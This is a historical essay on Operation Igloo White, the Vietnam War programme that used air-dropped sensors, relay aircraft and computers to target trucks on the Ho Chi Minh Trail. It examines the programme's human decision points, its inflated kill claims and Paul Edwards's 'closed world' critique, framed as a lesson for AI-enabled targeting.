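# Operation Igloo White and what it warns about AI-enabled targeting

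## How Igloo White came about and how it worked

Operation Igloo White was a United States military programme of the Vietnam War. It used air-dropped sensors, relay aircraft and computers to find North Vietnamese trucks in southern Laos so that other aircraft could bomb them. It ran from late 1967 to 1972, and the name, which dates from June 1968, now covers the whole programme. Supporters saw it as the start of an automated battlefield, while critics thought its operators judged success by the system's own readings and missed what was happening in the war itself. The debate has revived now that militaries use AI to find and propose targets. Much of it depends on facts about what the operators could learn from the equipment and who gave the order to bomb.

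### The Trail and the bombing of the North

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was the network of roads, rivers and footpaths, mostly in the mountains of Laos, that North Vietnam used to supply its war in the South. The North Vietnamese army's 559th Transportation Group began work on it in 1959, using porters and bicycles. Heavy truck traffic followed in 1965, and within seven years the network had grown to about four thousand miles, according to *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history (Nalty, 2005). Some of the roads ran parallel so that drivers could get around bombed stretches. The trucks ran mainly from November to April, because the summer monsoon turned the roads to mud.

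The United States first tried to affect the war in the South by bombing North Vietnam. Operation Rolling Thunder began in early 1965, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected that gradually heavier raids would persuade Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, to call off the war rather than lose what his country had built. When Ho kept fighting, American planners targeted supplies. In 1966 they bombed the oil depots, and analysts reported 80 percent of the storage at Haiphong destroyed, but the North Vietnamese kept moving fuel to small camouflaged dumps and the fighting in the South went on as before. McNamara calculated that every extra thousand sorties a month (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) would mean losing four aircraft and their crews and spending $20 million, with little to show for it. Senior officers concluded from the same record that Washington's limits on targets had weakened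 the campaign and that the remedy was to bomb harder.

### The McNamara Line

In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, proposed an alternative, a 160-mile barrier of minefields, barbed wire, ditches and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos. If the barrier stopped the infiltration, the United States could also stop bombing the North. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions, and that building the barrier would take up to four years. Admiral Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought it a waste of effort.

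McNamara went ahead anyway. He put the idea to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short projects for the Pentagon through a think tank, the Institute for Defense Analyses. They met in June 1966 and reported at the end of August that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war. They proposed replacing it with a barrier that aircraft would lay and monitor. It would have acoustic sensors adapted from submarine hunting, aspirin-sized mines that made a noise when stepped on or driven over, relay aircraft overhead, and a control centre with a record of each sensor's location. The United States built something close to this. The scientists also listed possible North Vietnamese countermeasures, including tricking the sensors and opening new routes, so these were foreseeable. According to Nalty, McNamara had decided to test a barrier before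 the scientists met, which detracts somewhat from the study.

Accounts disagree about whether General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, backed the barrier from the start. Some count him among the few senior officers who did. The best evidence is his memoir, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, in which he politely opposes the plan. He called the barrier "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", and objected that a fence works only if soldiers cover it with fire, which might tie down a battalion every mile or so. Generals' memoirs deserve some suspicion, but this passage fits what he was doing in 1966, when he wanted his battalions free to hunt the enemy inside South Vietnam. His enthusiasm for sensors dates from 1968.

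In September 1966 McNamara gave the job to Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, an Army research and engineering officer, whose staff took the deliberately dull name Defense Communications Planning Group. The Joint Chiefs now agreed, provided the money did not come out of more important projects. A year later McNamara announced a barrier to the press, and it became known as the "McNamara Line". The fence half of the barrier failed. The Marines began building strongpoints just south of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams in 1967, but North Vietnamese artillery shelled them, and work stopped early in 1968 with at most four major bases built.

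The half in Laos survived and began operating on 1 December 1967. It belonged to the Air Force, which had liked McNamara's idea least. Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, wrote in its plans that the sensors would add to its existing interdiction (attacks on supplies and reinforcements on their way to the front) and should not be considered a panacea.

The firmest cost figures are forecasts. According to Nalty, the Jason scientists guessed $800 million, excluding aircraft. McNamara told President Johnson in October 1966 that the whole barrier, including the fence, would cost about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Later writers often say the system cost about $1 billion a year to run, which is not comparable to McNamara's total. The sensors were cheap. In 1972, according to Nalty, the basic seismic model cost $619 and a model with an added microphone cost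 $1,452. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* says over 20,000 were dropped in Laos, which at the higher price comes to about $29 million. Earlier models may have cost more, but most of the money must have gone on development, the computer centre, and the aircraft that dropped the sensors, monitored their signals and responded to them.

### One convoy through the kill chain

Military planners now describe an attack as a kill chain: find a target, fix its position, track it, assign a weapon to it, strike it, and assess the result. The term came later than Igloo White, but the steps also describe how the operation worked. Suppose five trucks drive south one night in early 1968 through the valleys below Mu Gia Pass, one of the Trail's main entrances.

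Days or weeks earlier, an aircraft had dropped a string of four to eight sensors beside the road. Seismic sensors stuck in the soil and detected vibrations from passing vehicles. Acoustic sensors carried microphones, and many of them hung by parachute in the trees. Each sensor transmitted its own code, so analysts could tell where a signal came from if they knew where the sensor had landed. Knowing that was the hard part. *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), a report by an Air Force colonel who watched the system at work that March, reports that the Navy patrol planes that did most of the early dropping missed their marks by hundreds of metres. Crews photographed each release so that analysts could plot the sensor on a map.

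Sensors also failed quickly. Of the 886 that aircraft had dropped on the truck routes since December, 177 still worked on 23 March. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force reports that 80 percent were operational after the drop. Both figures can be right, because many sensors could have survived the landing and failed later. The museum's figure of 20,000 sensors is a running total for the war. The early equipment could tell only 837 sensors apart, and the computers' later limit was slightly more than 2,000. Shields (1971) records in *Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971* that the mines proved relatively ineffective and that by July 1968 the programme was chiefly a means of reconnaissance.

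The sensors' radios were too weak to reach Thailand, so an EC-121, a military version of a Lockheed airliner, circled overhead for hours with a crew of about twenty and relayed the signals. The Air Force hoped to replace it with the QU-22, a small Beechcraft that would fly by remote control, but in practice the QU-22 always carried a pilot. Its engine kept failing, and in 1971 the Air Force gave up on remote control.

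The signals went to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, run by a unit called Task Force Alpha. Its IBM 360 computers (model 40s at first, the more powerful model 65s from late 1968) logged every signal and, every five minutes, printed a sheet showing each sensor's activity minute by minute. An officer, usually a lieutenant, picked out the trucks, not the computer. He read the columns of numbers and looked for activity that moved from one sensor to the next at a plausible speed.

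Suppose two sensors lie 800 metres apart and a convoy triggers the second three minutes after the first. The convoy is travelling at 16 km/h. At that speed it will reach a point 4 km beyond the second sensor in 15 minutes, and the aircraft should meet it there. How long each sensor stays active gives a rough count of the trucks. Gatlin's worked example gives a result of five trucks travelling at 17 km/h.

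The estimate is imprecise if the sheet shows activity only to the minute. A gap of three minutes may then be anything from two to four, which puts the convoy's speed between 12 and 24 km/h and its arrival 10 to 20 minutes away. Using four sensors in a row, with 2.4 km and nine minutes between the first and the last, narrows the speed to between 14.4 and 18 km/h and the arrival to between 13 and 17 minutes. These estimates assume that the drivers neither stop nor turn off.

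The officer's estimate then went by radio to a C-130 transport that served Seventh Air Force as a flying command post. A controller on board decided whether to act on it. If he chose to, he sent attack aircraft and a forward air controller, a pilot in a light spotter plane who looked for the trucks. If the pilot found them, the attack aircraft bombed them. In the original design, a last string of sensors further down the road would count the trucks that got through.

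Most sensor reports did not lead to an air strike. Task Force Alpha reported moving trucks about 1,200 times in January 1968, and spotter pilots confirmed 79 of those reports, a little over 6 percent. The rest were not necessarily false. In 328 cases other strikes were already in progress, in 155 weather covered the target, and in 138 no spotter pilot was free. Another 374 were recorded as "no visual contact". If that means a pilot looked and saw nothing, pilots confirmed about one in six of the reports they checked, and trees may have hidden some of the missing trucks. Pilots in those months were also finding more trucks by eye than they could attack. Gatlin judged the sensors almost redundant for finding trucks at that time and place, but insisted that they might matter a good deal where targets were scarcer.

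### Who gave the orders

Task Force Alpha normally supplied intelligence, and Seventh Air Force decided what to bomb. From October 1968 to April 1969, during the first of its seasonal Commando Hunt bombing campaigns, the Air Force experimented with having Task Force Alpha direct strike aircraft over part of Laos from its own control room. Caine (1970), in *IGLOO WHITE, July 1968*, the sequel to Gatlin's report, says the campaign showed no need to control aircraft from the same place where the sensors were read. Control went back to the flying command posts.

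Commando Bolt, which started in November 1969, came closest to the push-button war that Igloo White was reputed to be. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer, the core of a three-man team, sat at IBM display screens on a balcony above the control room. When a string of sensors responded, they discussed whether the pattern meant trucks, and could ask a technician to listen through a microphone. If they were satisfied, they called up a map on which the computer drew a "worm" that moved down the road at the convoy's calculated speed. The computer also constantly updated the convoy's arrival times at a set of chosen points. The team picked a point and a minute and passed both to waiting aircraft. Jets with long-range radio navigation could bomb the point without seeing the ground. Aircrews did therefore bomb on a computer's prediction, but people still decided whether to believe the signals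 and called the strike.

The usual weapons were cluster bombs that covered an area about 3,000 feet long and 2,200 feet wide, or roughly 900 by 670 metres. A convoy at 16 km/h crosses 900 metres in a little under three and a half minutes. If the pattern ran along the road and was centred on the predicted spot, the convoy could therefore arrive about a minute and forty seconds early or late and still be inside it. The four-sensor estimate above is only just accurate enough for that, before any error in the aircraft's own navigation, which may be why the planners laid strings of eight to twelve sensors in these strike zones. Checking the results of strikes remained a weakness. By mid-January 1970 nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of the jets' strikes, mainly because of the weather.

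### What the sensors could not tell

At a Pentagon briefing in February 1971, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensor exploitation, explained why the bomb patterns were so wide. He said the ground sensors were "listening—not viewing—devices" that could not pinpoint each truck, so the Air Force used area weapons to cover the zone where it knew the trucks were.

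A seismic sensor also could not show whose truck was passing. The planners judged that by location, so in effect they had decided before any truck came along. Gatlin reproduces a Bangkok newspaper story in which an unnamed American source explains that the sensors were placed only where there were no friendly troops, so that they would not cause air raids on Laotian soldiers. The source did not mention civilians. A spotter pilot who went to look could in principle catch a mistake, but a jet pilot bombing a map reference through cloud could not.

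Wind, rain, thunder, earth tremors, gunfire, bombs and animals, especially frogs, also set off false alarms, and some sensors went off for no reason anyone could find. There were sometimes so many signals that they overloaded the computers. The volume also strained the officers at the tables, who rarely heard whether they had been right. Gatlin found that they grew less willing to declare a target when the readings were noisy, and less sure of the targets they did declare.

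Better equipment eased some of this. Operators could now check a tremor by ear with microphones they switched on remotely, though a later engine detector mistook lightning for ignition sparks. According to Caine, a Seventh Air Force analysis had found by November 1969 that the officers' truck counts were very close to what spotter pilots saw, with a slight tendency to overcount big convoys. This is real evidence of skill, but the comparison covered only convoys that a pilot had found, so it left out alarms that nobody checked and trucks on roads without sensors. In April 1971 Seventh Air Force estimated that its sensor strings covered 3.5 percent of the motorable routes in Laos. All these difficulties arose before the North Vietnamese tried to deceive the sensors.

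### Khe Sanh

The system had won its reputation early, at Khe Sanh rather than on the Trail. In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base there, in the north-western corner of South Vietnam. The Air Force had just begun to test its sensors against foot soldiers along the nearby border, and it switched them to defending the base. By 24 March the analysts in Thailand had produced 2,406 reports of possible targets and passed nearly all of them to the Marines. Gatlin could trace strikes on 471, and the Marines confirmed that their artillery had fired at 136 of the reported positions. He thought that many more strikes went unrecorded.

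The Marines, who had disliked the barrier, were pleased with the sensors. General Momyer of Seventh Air Force called the effort "highly successful". An evaluation by Westmoreland's headquarters, which Caine quotes, called the sensors instrumental in directing the air and artillery strikes that "broke the siege". The surviving figures cannot confirm that claim because they count targets fired on, not soldiers hit. Khe Sanh also suited the equipment unusually well, since the besiegers had to stay close to a fixed point and the Marines had guns within range of them at all hours. In Laos, truck drivers could hide along four thousand miles of routes, most of them beyond the reach of American artillery.

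It was still enough to change minds. Westmoreland had found the barrier "highly theoretical", but in a 1969 speech he described a future battlefield run by sensors and computers.

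## Westmoreland's case for the automated battlefield and Edwards's case against it

Westmoreland gave that speech on 14 October 1969 to the Association of the United States Army, a private body that supports the Army. He had left Vietnam the year before and was now Army Chief of Staff. Two days later Senator Barry Goldwater, an enthusiast for the new equipment, had the whole text printed in the Congressional Record (1969). Westmoreland spoke about the Army's own future and argued from what its soldiers had learned inside South Vietnam. He did not mention Igloo White or Laos.

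### The giant without eyes

Westmoreland began by acknowledging that the troops who arrived in 1965 had plenty of firepower, and helicopters that could carry them almost anywhere, but could not find the enemy. He said the Army was "not quite a giant without eyes", but that the description had some truth in it. By his account, the Army won whenever it fought, but the enemy chose the time of too many battles and avoided others by slipping into the jungle, going underground or crossing a border that American troops could not cross for political reasons. Commanders ended up using more and more of their infantry to search for the enemy.

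The Pentagon's research director pressed scientists to develop sensors for watching infiltration routes. In 1967, after successful tests, planners began to consider using them across the whole battlefield. Field experiments started in mid-1968, and Westmoreland said the Army had since become materially better at finding its enemy.

He fitted this into a history of armies spreading out over more ground. At Waterloo, more than 140,000 men crowded into less than three miles of front. The trenches of the First World War were still packed. Tanks and trucks let the armies of the Second World War spread out, and in Vietnam a single helicopter division covered hundreds of square miles. He thought that poor information still forced armies to mass, and that a commander who could watch the enemy all the time would need fewer soldiers.

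In the speech, Westmoreland discussed "fixing" the enemy, which means engaging him closely enough that he cannot leave before the heavier weapons arrive. Fixing takes a lot of troops and gets many of them killed. Westmoreland reasoned that an army that always knows where its enemy is and can hit him at once does not need to hold him in place. He said fixing would become "a problem primarily in time rather than space".

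A simple calculation supports Westmoreland. A man walking at 5 km/h covers about 83 metres in a minute. If a shell lands one minute after a sensor locates him, he must be within a circle of about two hectares. If it lands after ten minutes, he could be anywhere in about two square kilometres, an area a hundred times larger. Cutting the delay therefore removes much of the need for infantry to surround him. Westmoreland expected data links, computer-assisted analysis and automated fire control to almost eliminate the delay, and the first shot to hit nearly every time. He said artillery and aircraft already caused more than two-thirds of enemy casualties in Vietnam.

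Westmoreland still expected to need highly mobile troops to surround the enemy, block its way or push it to where the guns could do most damage. Commanders would still make the decisions, with the system's help. But he was confident that Americans wanted their country to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". He had already appointed a general to coordinate the work and was setting up a test centre at Fort Hood in Texas. He said that "no more than 10 years" should separate the Army from the automated battlefield.

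The ten years ran out in October 1979 without an automated battlefield. Westmoreland's argument about time was sound, but he assumed that a sensor could show who was there as well as where. He also did not discuss how an enemy might respond, although the Jason scientists had listed likely countermeasures in 1966. He expected sceptics to object that infantry were still doing most of the fighting in Vietnam, and he answered that British tanks in 1917 and the helicopters of the 1950s had looked unpromising too. Those are fair examples of clumsy machines that improved, but he picked them knowing how they had turned out, and many clumsy machines never improve.

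### The Senate asks what it has bought

Few members of Congress noticed. The first prominent critic was William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin. In a speech on 6 July 1970, he said that the Pentagon had spent almost $2 billion on an "electronic battlefield", that some people expected it to cost $20 billion eventually, and that Congress had never specifically authorised it (Congressional Record, 1970). More than 800 defence contractors had attended a secret briefing on the programme that January, so they knew more about it than most senators did.

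Some of Proxmire's figures were loose. He said research spending had grown more than 25-fold in a year, from $3.5 million to $82.8 million. That is just under 24-fold, and the smaller figure was one agency's budget for sensor studies, while the larger seems to cover research on the whole programme. His objections to the weapons themselves were better. He said the sensors could not distinguish soldiers from women and children, and the explosives that aircraft scattered with them would stay in the ground like old land mines, outside anyone's control. He also said the electronics were delicate, and that the military had already given up on one night-vision device because it could not survive handling in combat. Proxmire added that he was not necessarily against the programme but wanted information. He had sent Defense Secretary Melvin Laird seven questions, including how well the sensors had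 worked in battle.

Goldwater's reply appears in a hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper. He told the Senate that the programme was so secret that even the Armed Services Committee had been unable to hold hearings on it, and implied that Proxmire had disclosed it. The complaint was odd because Goldwater himself had put Westmoreland's speech into the public record nine months earlier. He also called the progress of the equipment "nothing short of fabulous".

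The committee's chairman, John Stennis, promised Proxmire answers. In November 1970 a subcommittee of three senators, Howard Cannon, Daniel Inouye and Goldwater, met in closed session for three days. Proxmire was not a member. Before the first witness spoke, Goldwater said he thought the system might be one of the "greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". The officers had brought sensors and laid them on the table, where they beeped when they detected movement in the room.

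The officers' best evidence came from the defence of American camps in South Vietnam. One general described a night when a camp's defenders killed some 78 attackers and its cooks still served a hot breakfast on time. There is no reason to doubt that sensors were useful for this. Anyone creeping towards a camp's perimeter at night was probably hostile, and the defenders were there to respond and could check the results in the morning. The Air Force had none of these advantages on the Trail.

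Proxmire's point about civilians came up, but Major General John Deane, who showed the senators the equipment, gave a weak answer. He said an operator might recognise the enemy from voices picked up by an acoustic sensor. Otherwise, he said, a commander had to rely on his judgement and on knowing where his own side's forces were. Deane added that the commanders he had known would not fire if they were in doubt. But a seismic sensor picks up no voices, and knowing where friendly troops are does not help a commander tell a farmer from an enemy soldier. Deane also conceded that the sensors would not work everywhere. The chalk under much of England, for instance, transmits vibrations badly, so the Army would need something new there.

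The Oregon Daily Emerald rightly singled out an exchange in which the subcommittee's director of investigations asked Major Jerry Hudson whether he had had much trouble with false alarms. Hudson replied that the people interpreting the signals had, but that the term was no longer used and a false alarm was now called a "non targetable activation". The new term was literally accurate, since a frog does activate a sensor, but it was also evasive because it made a mistake sound like one more category of result.

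The subcommittee found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion for the electronic battlefield, although the Pentagon had not spent all of it. Stennis had earlier corrected Proxmire's figure of $2 billion to $1.685 billion. These totals cover sensor programmes across the armed services, not just Igloo White.

### What Edwards means by a closed world

The historian Paul Edwards made the best-known case against this way of thinking in *The Closed World* (1996), a history of computers in the Cold War. One chapter runs from the operations research of the Second World War to the electronic battlefield. Edwards's shorter version of the argument, in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), opens with Igloo White and explains where the title comes from.

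The phrase "closed world" comes from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, who used it in 1968 for Shakespeare plays, such as *Hamlet*, whose action stays inside one bounded place, such as a castle or a walled city. The characters try to break in or get out, and the typical plot is a siege. The opposite is what the critic Northrop Frye called the "green world", like the forest in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where people wander in and out and the ordinary rules no longer apply.

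Edwards thought American leaders after 1945 saw the whole globe as a closed stage. In *Eindämmung*, a German summary of the book, he describes three ways in which their world was closed. The communist countries were a closed society that the West had to contain. The capitalist countries needed a shield around them. And the whole world had become a single struggle, so any war in a poor country counted as part of it. He uses "closed-world discourse" to mean everything that sustained this picture, including machines and working habits as well as speeches. Computers helped sustain it by doing real work in air defence and command, and by making total oversight look possible.

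Edwards's model case is SAGE, the computerised air-defence system that the United States built in the 1950s. Crews in windowless concrete blockhouses tracked aircraft as marks on a screen, while the computer worked out where to send the fighters. Edwards says that SAGE never worked particularly well and was easy to jam, yet the military modelled at least 25 other large command systems on it. Because the Soviet bombers never came, the crews never found out how far the picture on their screens differed from a real attack. In Laos, the United States faced a real enemy, so differences between the screen and the battlefield could become apparent.

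He moves from there to Igloo White in three steps, starting with what the operators saw. Screens in the control centre showed a forest full of people as a map grid with a white "worm" crawling across it, and the staff dealt only with the worm. The book's version, which a Brussels arts organisation reproduces in Constant's *The Closed World*, ends with the worm disappearing from the screen after the bombs have fallen. Somebody watching could easily think the trucks had been destroyed.

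Second, drawing on the military historian Martin van Creveld, Edwards argues that long chains of command and central control made it harder for those in charge to understand what was happening in the field. They managed by statistics instead, and those statistics came from the same system they were used to judge. Officials could then report overwhelming success while outsiders, such as the American embassy in Laos, doubted their truck figures.

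Finally, Edwards calls Igloo White a "microcosmic version" of the whole American approach to Vietnam, citing how Washington ran the bombing of the North. According to van Creveld, McNamara's office specified the targets, the weather in which pilots could attack them and the minimum training the pilots needed, and President Johnson helped choose targets. Electronic communications and data processing made this level of control possible. In both Igloo White and the bombing of the North, people far away controlled the violence through an abstract picture of it and justified it with numbers.

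### Where the argument fits and where it strains

The first step is the strongest, and the sensors' record elsewhere supports it. Khe Sanh, where the system won its reputation, was a siege, and for a few months the war there did resemble the closed world on the map. The officers' stories about camp perimeters also involve enclosed places. The Trail was much closer to Frye's green world, a forest with no edge that anyone could guard, where drivers could always take another road. Unlike most cultural theories of technology, Edwards's idea helps predict where such a system will do well and where it will struggle.

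The comparison with the whole war is weaker, because Igloo White started as a challenge to the official numbers. The Jason scientists proposed their barrier because they thought the bombing of the North had failed, and the generals one would expect to speak for the closed world mostly disliked the idea. Edwards could answer that a barrier is literally a form of containment, and that both sides in 1966 thought of South Vietnam as a space the United States could seal with the right method. But if the people who distrusted the official picture shared a discourse with the people who produced it, that discourse cannot explain why they disagreed, or why McNamara followed one group rather than the other.

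Central control is also a poor description of how the sensor system normally worked, since the computer centre directed strikes only in the experiment of 1968 and 1969 and in Commando Bolt. The equipment allowed more central control than the Air Force usually wanted. Having a control room therefore did not automatically lead the higher command in Saigon, or Washington, to trust bad statistics, though this does not excuse them for doing so.

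Nalty offers a plainer explanation of the campaign's trouble. He attributes it to jungle cover, the resilience of the North Vietnamese and their control over the pace of the fighting, the limits of the technology, and poor information about the Trail. Only the last is close to Edwards's argument, since even a staff with no illusions would still have had to find trucks under trees. The foreword to Nalty's history draws a modest lesson, that what fails on one battlefield may succeed on another years later. Nalty's causes can explain why the bombing did so little, but something like Edwards's account is still needed to explain why officials went on believing that it did a great deal.

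### Checking the vivid details

Readers tend to remember Edwards's description of the control room better than his theory, but several details in the description are doubtful. He describes technicians bent over banks of video displays in 1968. However, the Air Force colonel who watched the centre at work in March 1968 saw officers reading columns of numbers on printed sheets. The display screens with the worm belong to Commando Bolt, which began in November 1969.

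Edwards also gets the order of events wrong. He has the worm appear when a sensor picks up a signal, but in Commando Bolt it appeared only after the team had decided that the signals meant trucks. The worm was therefore a forecast based on a human judgement, and it would have moved down the road at the same speed even if the trucks had stopped for the night. Edwards understates his own case here, because the men at the screens were watching their own prediction and were further removed from events in the jungle than he realised.

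Edwards says the whole process normally took no more than five minutes. That is hard to reconcile with the team's need to wait for a pattern across several sensors, since a convoy could take nine minutes to pass four of them. Closer spacing would shorten the wait, and five minutes might be right for the interval between the team's decision and the bombs. The figure might also come from the early computers, which printed a new sheet every five minutes.

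Edwards's claim that the centre's computers could release the bombs automatically matters more, because it would remove the last person from the sequence. In the Air Force accounts of Commando Bolt, the team only passed on a place and a time, and the aircrew did the bombing with the jet's own navigation equipment. Edwards may have confused the equipment on the aircraft with the computers on the ground. His statement that in most cases no American ever saw the target is much closer to the truth for Commando Bolt's jets than for early 1968, when a spotter pilot normally found the trucks before anyone attacked them.

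The standard sensors stuck in the soil or hung from parachutes in the trees. A few others may have looked like animal droppings, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The famous remark about having wired the Trail "like a drugstore pinball machine" is less well supported than its fame suggests. Edwards writes only that an unnamed technician "is reported to have said" it, and his sources for the whole account are two books published in 1976 and 1986. The remark may be genuine, but it can't show how the staff in general thought about their work.

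Edwards's errors leave little of his claim that Igloo White was an automatic killing machine, since people judged the signals, chose the target point and flew the aircraft. The errors do not affect his claim that those people worked from a picture they could rarely check, which does not depend on the machine acting alone. Nearly all the errors make Igloo White seem faster and more automatic than it was, which is awkward for Edwards because its admirers liked to describe it the same way.

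## What Igloo White achieved: truck counts, deception and supplies delivered

For Igloo White to help the war in the South, the sensors had to detect the trucks, the strikes had to destroy them, and the losses had to leave the North Vietnamese army short of supplies. The Air Force's reports tended not to separate these steps, so a rising truck count looked like proof that the whole campaign was working. There is fairly good evidence that the sensors detected trucks, but poor evidence that the strikes destroyed them. The evidence on supplies mostly contradicts the Air Force's claims.

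### Detecting the traffic

The sensors generally worked on the roads that had them. After the first Commando Hunt campaign, Seventh Air Force surveyed gunship crews, forward air controllers and staff officers, and received 159 replies. According to Nalty, 35 percent called the computer centre's intelligence entirely accurate, and only 4 percent said it was wrong as much as half the time. Some respondents worked at Task Force Alpha and were rating their own work, but the aircrews had less reason to rate it favourably.

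The CIA also ran ground patrols that watched the roads. In the wet season of 1969, their reports tended to match sensor data showing that traffic had fallen. Task Force Alpha went further and concluded that the Trail was "quite effectively interdicted" from June through September. But the patrols had found moderate traffic on one road during the worst of the July rain, and convoys of 25 trucks near Mu Gia Pass in early September.

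A quiet sensor string did not show whether trucks were moving through the next valley, and the Air Force never had a complete map of the roads. During the 1971–72 dry season, its intelligence staff found about 300 miles of previously unknown road, some of which may have been there for years, in a truck network they estimated at 3,300 miles.

### How a truck became a kill

Most truck kill claims came from aircrews, who attacked at night, watched for a fire or an explosion, and reported the result. Seventh Air Force's analysts added up these reports, along with any wrecks that showed on aerial photographs, but had almost no way to send someone to check on the ground.

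Totals of trucks destroyed in different years are not strictly comparable, because the scoring rules changed. During the first Commando Hunt campaign, a gunship crew could claim a truck as destroyed if a single 20-mm shell stopped it, while a truck that a bomb overturned counted only as damaged. By November 1971, a truck had to explode or catch fire to count as destroyed.

The AC-130 gunship, a transport aircraft with guns firing from one side, accounted for 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks that Seventh Air Force first claimed for 1970–71, or about 61 percent. Its crews videotaped the images from their night cameras to try to prove their claims, but photo interpreters could confirm no more than half the reported hits because fires and explosions blinded the cameras. The unconfirmed hits may have been real, but even a confirmed hit did not prove that the truck was permanently out of action.

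Officers who took part disagreed about the figures. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews claimed a kill only if the truck blew up or burned. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in an air control centre, called the totals "impossible to prove". Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Negus, a gunship pilot, remembered huge fires at night and then reconnaissance flights the next day that found "nothing there, not a thing". He thought the North Vietnamese had repaired the trucks or cleared them away.

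He may have been partly right. Another gunship pilot had seen a photograph of someone changing a truck's tyres less than an hour after an attack. But Leonard Sullivan, a senior Pentagon research official who otherwise supported the campaign, thought the claims implied at least ten wrecks per mile of road, but the photographs did not show them. He also doubted that a 20-mm or 40-mm gun could destroy a truck even with a direct hit. He suggested counting trucks as "disabled" rather than destroyed, since a broken truck still needed mechanics and spare parts.

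Trucks could also be repaired and hit again, so one truck could be counted several times. In spring 1971 Task Force Alpha's analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos. The 20,926 claims for that season averaged 103 a night over 203 days, enough to hit every truck on the Trail once every 33 days. That rate is easier to believe if mechanics kept returning the same trucks to the road, but then the total is a count of hits and a poor measure of how many trucks North Vietnam lost.

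### The totals and the discounts

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Seventh Air Force's combined claims of trucks destroyed and damaged for three dry seasons. The other columns show those claims reduced using two discounts that officials used at the time.

| Dry season | Claimed | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
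| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 36,000 | 25,200 | 9,000 |

The 30 percent figure comes from the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee, whose April 1971 commentary the magazine quotes. They wrote that most American officials, "even Air Force officers", discounted the truck claims by roughly that much, and that the claims for the last year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the claims by 75 percent. The magazine calls the agencies' formula arbitrary, and the staff only described a habit they had observed, so neither discount is a measurement.

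Truck imports are a better check. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970, according to Nalty, which makes fewer than 18,000 over the three years. The claims are twice that, and still well above it after a 30 percent discount. The Defense Intelligence Agency's computer model of the truck fleet used lower kill figures than the Air Force's, but it still ran out of trucks fourteen times during 1969.

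The Air Force at first tried to subtract its kills from North Vietnam's stock of trucks. It gave up when analysts realised that Soviet and East European factories were making about 50,000 trucks a month and could replace any loss. In 1969 analysts tended to compare kills with the number of trucks sighted instead. This was a reasonable way to judge a night's flying, but dropping the comparison with North Vietnam's stock removed the only check that could have shown the claims were too high.

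The best defence of the claims comes from the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He said this did not prove the claims, but it meant there was no gross discrepancy to discredit them at the outset.

Mark's argument has some merit because he compares imports only with trucks destroyed, leaving out those damaged. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 4,356 trucks in the first dry season and 6,428 in the second, each close to a year's imports. Its claim of nearly 10,000 in the third season doesn't fit the import figures well. Over the three seasons, it claimed about 20,800 trucks destroyed, while fewer than 18,000 were imported.

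But this match requires nearly every imported truck to have gone to the Trail and been lost there, and the fleet in Laos seems to have grown. Task Force Alpha put it at 872 trucks at most in the summer of 1968, and at 3,375 in 1971. If those estimates are roughly right, about 2,500 of the imported trucks enlarged the fleet. That leaves about 15,500 to replace losses, or about 5,000 a year, and some of those trucks must have worn out or served elsewhere. North Vietnam could also have drawn on older trucks from other regions, so 5,000 a year is not a strict limit on losses. Still, these figures suggest that the Air Force destroyed thousands of trucks but claimed many more than it destroyed.

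The published figures do not separate the trucks that Igloo White's sensors found from the rest, so even a perfect count would not show what Igloo White achieved. The AC-130 gunships mostly found their targets with their own onboard equipment. In Commando Bolt, jets bombed a point on the road where trucks were predicted to be. Major General Alton Slay, Seventh Air Force's operations chief in 1972, said nobody could prove that Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

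### Fooling the sensors and fooling the pilots

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. One of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his men could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run and the object seemed to fall more slowly, so they knew roughly where to search. A soldier who had walked the Trail said his guides pointed out sensors with hand signals, and the whole battalion hurried past in silence. In a recording the Air Force played for a Senate committee, a work crew chops down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches and screams as the tree falls on them.

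There is less evidence that they fed the sensors false signals. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that they drove animals up the Trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool the "people sniffer", a sensor that detected the chemicals in sweat and urine. The magazine does not say how often they did this or whether any bombs followed. Nalty suggests that they could "perhaps" have deceived a sensor by playing a recording of truck noises, but this is not a documented case.

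These tricks would also have had trouble imitating a convoy convincingly. The officers in Thailand looked for activity moving at a truck's speed, and an animal walking at 4 km/h would take four times as long as a convoy to get from one sensor to the next. A tape recorder beside one microphone would not set off the next microphone down the road. Animals and recordings could still add noise, which might have hidden a real convoy on a busy night, but no figures show how many bombs they drew onto empty road.

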